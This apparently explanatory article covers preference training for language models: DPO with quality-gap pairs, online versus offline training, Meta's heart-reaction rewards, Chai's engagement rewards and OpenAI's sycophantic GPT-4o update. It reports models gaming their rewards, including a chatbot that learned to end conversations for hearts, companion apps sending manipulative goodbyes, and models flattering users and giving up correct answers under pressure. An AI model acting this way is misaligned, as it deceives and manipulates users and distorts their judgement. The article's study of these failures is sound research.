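Their simplest test used bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. The pairs taught the model that more headings were better, but not how many to use.

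Geng and colleagues then tried to match Tülu 3 without strong models. They kept its prompts and its pre-DPO model, but took the preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's original pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5. GPT-4o rated the larger model's answer better in 80.5 per cent of cases, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9.

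They also proved that this can work in a much simpler setting, where a model is a list of weights that sorts inputs into two classes. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the correct weights, its accuracy is

$$1-\frac{\arccos(\alpha)}{\pi}$$

Suppose that a student has an $\alpha_0$ of 0.6, which makes it right 70 per cent of the time. Its two teachers have an $\alpha_c$ of 0.3 and an $\alpha_r$ of 0.1, so they are right 60 and 53 per cent of the time. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its weights along the difference between the teachers' weights. That difference points partly towards the correct weights, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. The student can improve if

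$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle$$

where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the errors in the three models' weights, after scaling each set of weights to length one. The left side is 0.128 here, so the overlap between the student's error and the difference in the teachers' errors must be below 0.21. With many weights, unrelated errors hardly overlap at all, so the condition nearly always holds. Training still has to stop before the student absorbs too many of the teachers' errors.

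Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors are related. An error that both teachers make equally often cancels out, but one that the stronger teacher makes more often does not, and it does the most harm if the student already tends to make it.

A gap in quality did not always help in practice either. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. A wider gap generally produced a better model, up to about 0.55 points, after which the benefit levelled off. The two datasets that made the model worse both paired Qwen 2.5 72B with another large model. Training on them made both the preferred and rejected answers less likely, the displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop in likelihood was especially harmful because both answers were much better than the model's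 own.

### The gap can also transmit bad habits

Larger models are often more sycophantic than smaller ones, so pairs that favour the larger model's answers can teach sycophancy. Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then pushing back with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model gave up a correct answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent of the time after it, and reinforcement learning did not reduce the figure.

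Most of the increase came from the pairs written by the two Qwen models. Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 per cent of the time, and reversing their labels cut that to 0.6 per cent. The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the resulting models gave in.

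Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4 per cent of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. None of those 11 showed a model giving up a correct answer under pressure. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that looked most responsible for this habit had little effect on it. Six other methods that learn from good and bad answers, including IPO and KTO, increased the habit at least as much as DPO did. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers increased it less than half as much as DPO.

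The pairs GPT-4.1 judged also caused less than half of the full dataset's increase in sycophancy. The official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on judged answers from many models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. Blank and colleagues suggest that using many models makes the preferred answers less likely to come mainly from a very sycophantic one. Developers who use only two models can compare them for known faults before generating any pairs, but this won't reveal faults nobody has thought to test for.

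### Stored answers or fresh ones

Ai2 finalised its pairs before DPO began, and Olmo 3 did not write the answers in the Qwen pairs. Several studies in 2024 suggested that training a model on its own current answers would work better. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues had the model write two answers to a prompt, asked an AI judge to choose between them, and immediately updated the model with DPO's loss. People preferred the resulting models to ones trained with ordinary DPO. *What Is Missing* (2026) used this online form of DPO because it needs neither a reward model nor a stored set of answers.

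Xu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO, which trains on fresh answers, did better than ordinary DPO. Tang and colleagues (2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods, and concluded that neither the quality nor the coverage of the stored data alone could explain it. But PPO differs from DPO in its algorithm as well as its data, so comparing them does not show how much the fresh answers contribute.

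Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on answers from a copy of itself, and varied how often they updated the copy. They never updated it in offline training, updated it after every step in online training, and updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online training. They also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

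For mathematics, software checked the answers, and each pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. For chat, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers to each. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat tests with AI judges.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
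| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers made much more difference than the choice of algorithm, but they didn't have to be completely fresh. In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, though in chat, training at that interval was too unstable. Semi-online training also has a practical advantage, because the copy can answer many prompts in parallel while it stays fixed.

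The experiments covered only one starting model, and online training also caused problems. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this. The chat answers also grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The researchers therefore adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

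Fresh answers help because they contain the model's current mistakes. Suppose a model often invents sources, and training on stored pairs stops this. If the model then starts padding its answers, the stored pairs may contain no similar padding, so training on them does little to discourage it. New answers from the model will include some padded ones, which a judge can mark down. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that training on a model's own answers can correct failures that outside data may not expose.

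Online training probably also limits displacement, because the model will soon write some of the answers that gained the lost probability, and the judge can then label them. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the preferred answers did not become substantially less likely, and adding an imitation term to prevent such a drop did not help.

None of this requires real users. A developer can reuse stored prompts and have an AI judge, a reward model or a program label the new answers. Users would add new prompts and their own reactions, but the developer can show a model its current mistakes without them, as long as the judge recognises those mistakes. A judge biased towards padded answers will also reward padding in the new ones.

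These results don't show that Ai2 should have used online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues took their offline pairs from the starting model itself and did not test pairs from two other models chosen for the large gap between them. Olmo 3 also trains on its own fresh answers in the reinforcement learning stage, which could correct some mistakes that the stored pairs don't cover.

### Where DPO fits in 2026

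Several model developers still used DPO in 2026, though at different stages of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order as for Olmo 3: imitation, then DPO with delta learning, then reinforcement learning. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after it. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) first learned to match a larger model's word probabilities, then was trained with DPO in one pass over stored preference pairs. Its developers averaged the implicit reward over the tokens in each answer so that length would not affect the result. Further imitation and reinforcement learning followed.

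Other developers have moved to online DPO. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral used it as the last training stage for its reasoning models, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation and instruction following. Mistral removed the written reasoning before a reward model scored the answers, so the scores depended on what a user would read. These reports are too few to show how common either form of DPO is among the largest developers.

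The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO for a model that handles both images and text. The current version of the model wrote the answers, and training weighted each preference by the reward model's confidence, so a 55 per cent preference had less effect than a near-certain one. Earlier versions had sometimes produced answers that never ended, and this stage reduced the rate to 3.8 per cent. The model's own answers would have included this fault at its actual rate, while stored answers from other models might have contained few examples of it.

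## Meta's Love reactions: users' clicks as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind the chatbot to earn more hearts. They argue that paid labellers who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' preferences. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but it also began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

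This was batch training on hearts from past conversations, not live RL like Cursor's.

### Choosing a signal

Users give hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues could also have used thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, the mood of the user's next message, or whether the user kept talking or came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

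To check that link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how many prompts each person sent on the first day and how often that person asked for images. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage points higher share of replies on the first day had 1.08 times the odds of staying. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If half of new users normally stayed, 1.08 times the odds would correspond to 51.9 per cent staying.

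This is a weak basis for choosing hearts over thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the result doesn't show that getting more hearts would make anyone return. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They also read samples and found that hearts tended to go to encouraging, positive replies.

### Predicting hearts

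The team trained a reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Only one message in a thousand got a heart, so a model could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always predicting no heart. To prevent this, the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10 per cent, or 100,000 of the million examples. It takes about 100 million messages to collect that many hearts, so although the labels are free, only a very popular product can gather enough of them.

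Each heart rates a single reply, as in the data that KTO uses, so the reward model is never trained on two replies to the same prompt. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, marked good or bad. A reward model trained on these single marks was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. However, the marks came from people who had compared two answers, which a user giving a heart has not done. The user may also be reacting to an earlier reply or just be in a good mood.

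Given a reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the reward model scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising happy conversations rather than good replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where the models for predicting user signals relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

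In a more practical test, Han and colleagues scored the answers of ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with changes in the rate of hearts in past A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate before a release whether a new version would gain or lose hearts. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise this score, and the correlation could weaken once training targets it.

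The reward model was poor at telling correct factual answers from incorrect ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals. People who ask for something harmful rarely give a heart to a refusal, and a missing heart doesn't distinguish a proper refusal from a useless answer. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward.

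### What more hearts cost

The team started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. They trained it with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The helpfulness and safety reward models had learned from paid labellers, who therefore still supplied most of the signal.

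Each training run took one to two days on 256 GPUs, which would cost about $12,000 to $25,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for Olmo 3.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
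| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentage changes in these scores mean little. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger drop, 0.25 points, means a labeller would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52 per cent.

Safety violations rose by about an eighth in both versions. The bias against refusals probably contributed, but adding any third goal would have reduced the other two goals' share of the total weight. With hearts weighted at 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70 to 54 per cent of the total.

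The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. When a user thanked it, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring reply wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Reply length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the result is mainly about how people like a companion to sound.

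### How the model learned to say goodbye

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Presumably, the user had often already decided to leave, and that decision led to both the farewell and the heart. The reward model learned only that the two went together, so it gave high scores to replies that sounded like endings, and the policy learned to write them. Because the reward covered one reply at a time, it did not directly penalise cutting a useful conversation short.

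One reply answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user was unhappy, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind. A higher-scoring reply listed places to find support instead of asking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly.

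The word "bye" itself explains little of the 28 per cent gain. If the extra farewells received hearts at twice the average rate, as before, they would raise the total by about 2 per cent. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone and from endings that did not use the word.

Thumbs-ups have the same weakness. Nie and colleagues found that users usually gave them at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and compared the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also tended not to give a thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, but to give one to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when asking first had improved the final answer.

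Han and colleagues controlled the habit mainly by keeping the weight on hearts low. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, though "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as in the baseline. They also suggest, but had not yet tried, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a farewell would be rewarded only if the user was ready to leave.

### Counting the extra hearts

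The live test assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. With a million prompts and a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, and the other two about 1,097 and 1,280. If every prompt were independent, the gains in standard errors would be

$$\frac{97}{\sqrt{1{,}000+1{,}097}}\approx 2.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{280}{\sqrt{1{,}000+1{,}280}}\approx 5.9$$

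A z-score above 1.96 usually counts as statistically significant. Even on this assumption, the smaller gain could plausibly be between 7 and 187 hearts, or 0.7 to 19 per cent.

Han and colleagues do treat every prompt as independent, but one user sends many prompts, and some people give hearts much more freely than others. A single enthusiast who gave hearts to 100 replies would outweigh the whole gain of 97. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is

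$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

when each user sends $m$ prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's reactions. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of just 0.02 gives a $D$ of 1.18, which is enough to make the 9.7 per cent gain fall short of significance. The 28 per cent gain would remain significant until $D$ reached about 9.

The larger gain is therefore probably real, but the smaller one is uncertain. That matters because Han and colleagues think the version with the smaller gain better balances hearts and helpfulness. They also chose hearts partly for their link with retention, but they report no effect on retention from the live test.

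### Rewarding longer conversations

Two years earlier, Chai, an app on which people talk to AI characters, had used much more common signals. Its developer, Chai Research, reported serving over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20 per cent of these replies, edited 3 per cent and rated 1 per cent. Requests for a new reply on Chai were therefore about 200 times as common as hearts on Meta AI.

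In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on these signals. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This changed which replies people saw without changing the chatbot's weights. In the best case, conversations became 70 per cent longer. The researchers then compared three reward models over 30 days, each against a chatbot without one.

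| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Users request a new reply right after an answer they dislike, whereas they continue or end conversations for many reasons. Delays and distractions also affect length. In one test, adding a one-second wait before each reply shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

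About 84 per cent of ratings gave the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10 per cent. Avoiding bad replies may therefore matter more than seeking the best ones, but you can't tell from a missing heart whether a reply was bad or just ordinary.

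Ratings can also reward superficial changes. In Latent Space's interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said he could make any language model "20% funnier" just by training it to swear.

A reward for continuing conversations could teach the model to stop people from leaving, whereas hearts rewarded it for ending conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six companion apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37 per cent of the time on average, for example by making the user feel guilty. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5 per cent. The sixth app, which focuses on wellbeing, never replied manipulatively.

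De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies in an experiment. After a plain goodbye from the chatbot, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more. Curiosity explained much of that line's effect. Anger helped explain why people answered the manipulative replies in general, but enjoyment did not. The audit doesn't show how the companies trained their models, and the manipulative replies may have other causes. But a reward model that predicts whether the user will reply would probably give the "one more thing" line a high score.

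### Comparing texts on equal terms

Hearts come from different users in different conversations, so the effect of the reply is hard to isolate. Facebook advertisers often run several texts with the same image and target audience, which makes the texts easier to compare fairly. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, turned these texts into preference pairs, preferring the one that a larger share of viewers had clicked on. A reward model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict each text's click rate separately.

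The team used this reward model and PPO to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They added a penalty for length because the model's texts had tended to become too long. In a ten-week trial, the team gave 34,849 advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the average click rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 13 per cent. Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their adverts.

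Jiang and colleagues randomised and analysed the trial by advertiser, so thousands of views of one advert did not count as thousands of independent results. Their p-value of 0.03 is therefore more trustworthy than the similar one for Meta AI's smaller gain in hearts. Clicks were still a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to provide a reliable signal. Text that attracted clicks from curious people who bought nothing would have earned the same reward as text that led to sales. AdLlama was also trained in a single round on old data, so it did not learn from how its own adverts performed.

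### Users' signals in a supporting role

Meta explicitly aimed to increase engagement with its AI characters. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. They compared each of the eight versions released after the public launch with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test, measuring how regularly people used the characters and how much use there was among those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions improved both measures, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in regularity and 19.4 per cent in amount of use. Both measures average over users rather than messages, which avoids treating one person's many messages as independent.

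Even so, the team decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because the policy could too easily exploit biases in the predictions. The team based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators, and used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help choose which answers the model should imitate.

Paid judgements did not prevent reward hacking either. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated version 12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, while one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 per cent. In the live test, use fell by 2.9 per cent. The model had also started using far more emojis. The team now treats a preference rate above 65 per cent, or a large gap between the two reward models' rates, as a warning.

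In one A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version also increased use by 10.6 per cent, compared with training on prompts from older versions.

Users' behaviour still influenced the characters, because the A/B tests helped the team judge which changes to keep. Engagement was therefore a reward for whole versions rather than single replies, which gave the team time to notice problems such as the emojis. But the two measures track only usage, so a version that people kept using out of curiosity or irritation could score as well as one they enjoyed.

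## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta limited how often its chatbot said goodbye by giving users' heart reactions only a small weight in the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The resulting model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

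### From release to rollback

OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could tell something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

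Flattery was the easiest part of the problem to notice. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* reports that ChatGPT told one user "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". When another user asked about their choice to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats, ChatGPT replied that the choice wasn't wrong, "just revealing".

More seriously, OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, increasingly for deeply personal advice, and the company admitted that it had not made this use a primary focus.

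### How one more reward can change the winner

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Like Meta, OpenAI gives each signal a weight.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what that signal was.

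An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone has written a furious message to their sister and asks ChatGPT whether to send it. Answer A suggests waiting until morning. Answer B says that the anger is justified and the sister needs to hear it. The primary reward gives A 0.8 and B 0.6, while a model of users' thumbs gives A 0.4 and B 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the totals are

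$$R_A = 0.8 + 0.4w \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_B = 0.6 + 0.9w$$

B wins when $w$ exceeds 0.4. Suppose the developer also adds a reward for friendliness, which gives A 0.5 and B 0.8.

| Rewards in use | A: wait until morning | B: send it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Primary, plus thumbs at a weight of 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | A |
| Primary, plus thumbs at a weight of 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
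| Primary, plus friendliness at a weight of 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | A |
| Primary, plus both at a weight of 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.11 | B |

The primary reward is 0.2 points higher for A in every row. At a weight of 0.3, neither new reward changes the winner on its own, but the two together do. A developer who tested them separately would see no problem with this pair of answers.

There is limited evidence that this happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account gives the reward signals' weights or compares the released model with one trained without the thumbs signal. The other changes may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

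Later reporting puts more of the blame on users' approval. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But it also reports that the version OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. A reward introduced in April can't have caused a fault already present in March, although it could have made it worse.

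This was batch training, not live RL, and OpenAI tested several candidate models before releasing one.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the company's rules discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

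By both OpenAI's account and its employees', people who tried the model by hand noticed a problem before release, though OpenAI's account is less specific. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

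Despite that warning, OpenAI released the update because it had done well in an A/B test. OpenAI's small tests on users track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to four employees, people preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI later called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

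Random assignment lets an A/B test show that a new version caused a change in what the test measures, but not that the measure is a good one. Suppose the old model gets a thumbs-up on 700 of every 1,000 rated answers and the new one gets 740. The extra 40 may come from better answers or from people who enjoyed being told they were right. Collecting more ratings won't remove the effect of flattery, just as it won't remove an AI judge's bias. If training on these ratings has made a model more flattering, a test that counts them will record the change as an improvement.

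Return visits seem to offer a more independent check, because a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not directly include them. But they only help if flattery makes people less likely to return.

Users who tested the model had liked it, but complaints began as soon as it was released to everyone. This may be because average approval can rise even when a minority strongly dislikes a change. Praise may also seem less sincere once people see that everyone is getting it. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential".

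### What agreeable answers do to the people who like them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to sycophantic answers, using three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that was set either to side with them or not to. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

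Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it. Cheng and colleagues had reported the same pattern in a 2025 preprint with the same title.

After a live chat with the sycophantic model, participants also rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" in the conflict and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

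These results cast doubt on return visits as a check, since the answers that distorted people's judgement also made them more inclined to come back. A thumbs-down is unlikely to help much either, because the user has to notice the problem first. According to Stanford's account of the research (2026), participants rated the two kinds of AI as objective equally often. Making the answers sound less warm and human did not significantly reduce their effect on participants' judgement, so removing gushing language would probably not be enough.

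The experiments support OpenAI's explanation but do not show how large the effect was in ChatGPT. Participants filled in rating scales after one reading or conversation, whereas ChatGPT's users choose whether to give feedback. Participants also said they intended to return, but the researchers did not track whether they did. The experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of criticism rather than liking for flattery.

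### Paid labellers lean the same way

Going back to paid labellers might not solve OpenAI's problem, because paid crowdworkers' choices can also favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

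A reward model can learn this preference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and scored possible answers with the reward model used for Claude 2. It rated a persuasive sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user, above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers generally preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so when they chose a sycophantic answer, its argument may have persuaded them, rather than its agreement pleasing them.

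*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared paid labellers with users more directly. It used Anthropic's crowdworker data, votes by the public on the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. An AI judge graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

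| Comparisons | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena's users | Community Alignment's annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, Arena's users favoured agreement no more than the crowdworkers did, but they favoured it much more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, or when the stakes were high. Agreement does the most harm in those cases. The three groups judged different questions and answers, though, so the differences may not come entirely from who was judging.

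An AI judge would not necessarily avoid the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values such as empathy and social harmony that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values rather than suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. That makes memory a plausible contributor to the April problem, although the test did not involve ChatGPT's memory feature.

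Sycophancy can also arise before preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, including Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the sycophancy scores of models that had only learned to imitate examples were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

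This seems to conflict with the finding by Blank and colleagues that DPO made Olmo 3 7B Instruct give up correct answers far more often. When Yang and colleagues ran their version of the test on a 7B Olmo 3 model, that rate rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. They pressed the model with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of them citing sources, so it may already have been giving in too often before DPO for the training to make much difference. Neither experiment used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a product's users. But if models are already sycophantic after imitation training, a reward based on those ratings only has to weaken whatever was restraining the sycophancy, which is how OpenAI described the April update.

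### What changed afterwards

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. In its second, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over behaviour problems, including personality, even when A/B tests looked good. The commitment to block launches addresses the April decision most directly, because it lets staff stop an update that users like. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help less if people stay satisfied with flattery.

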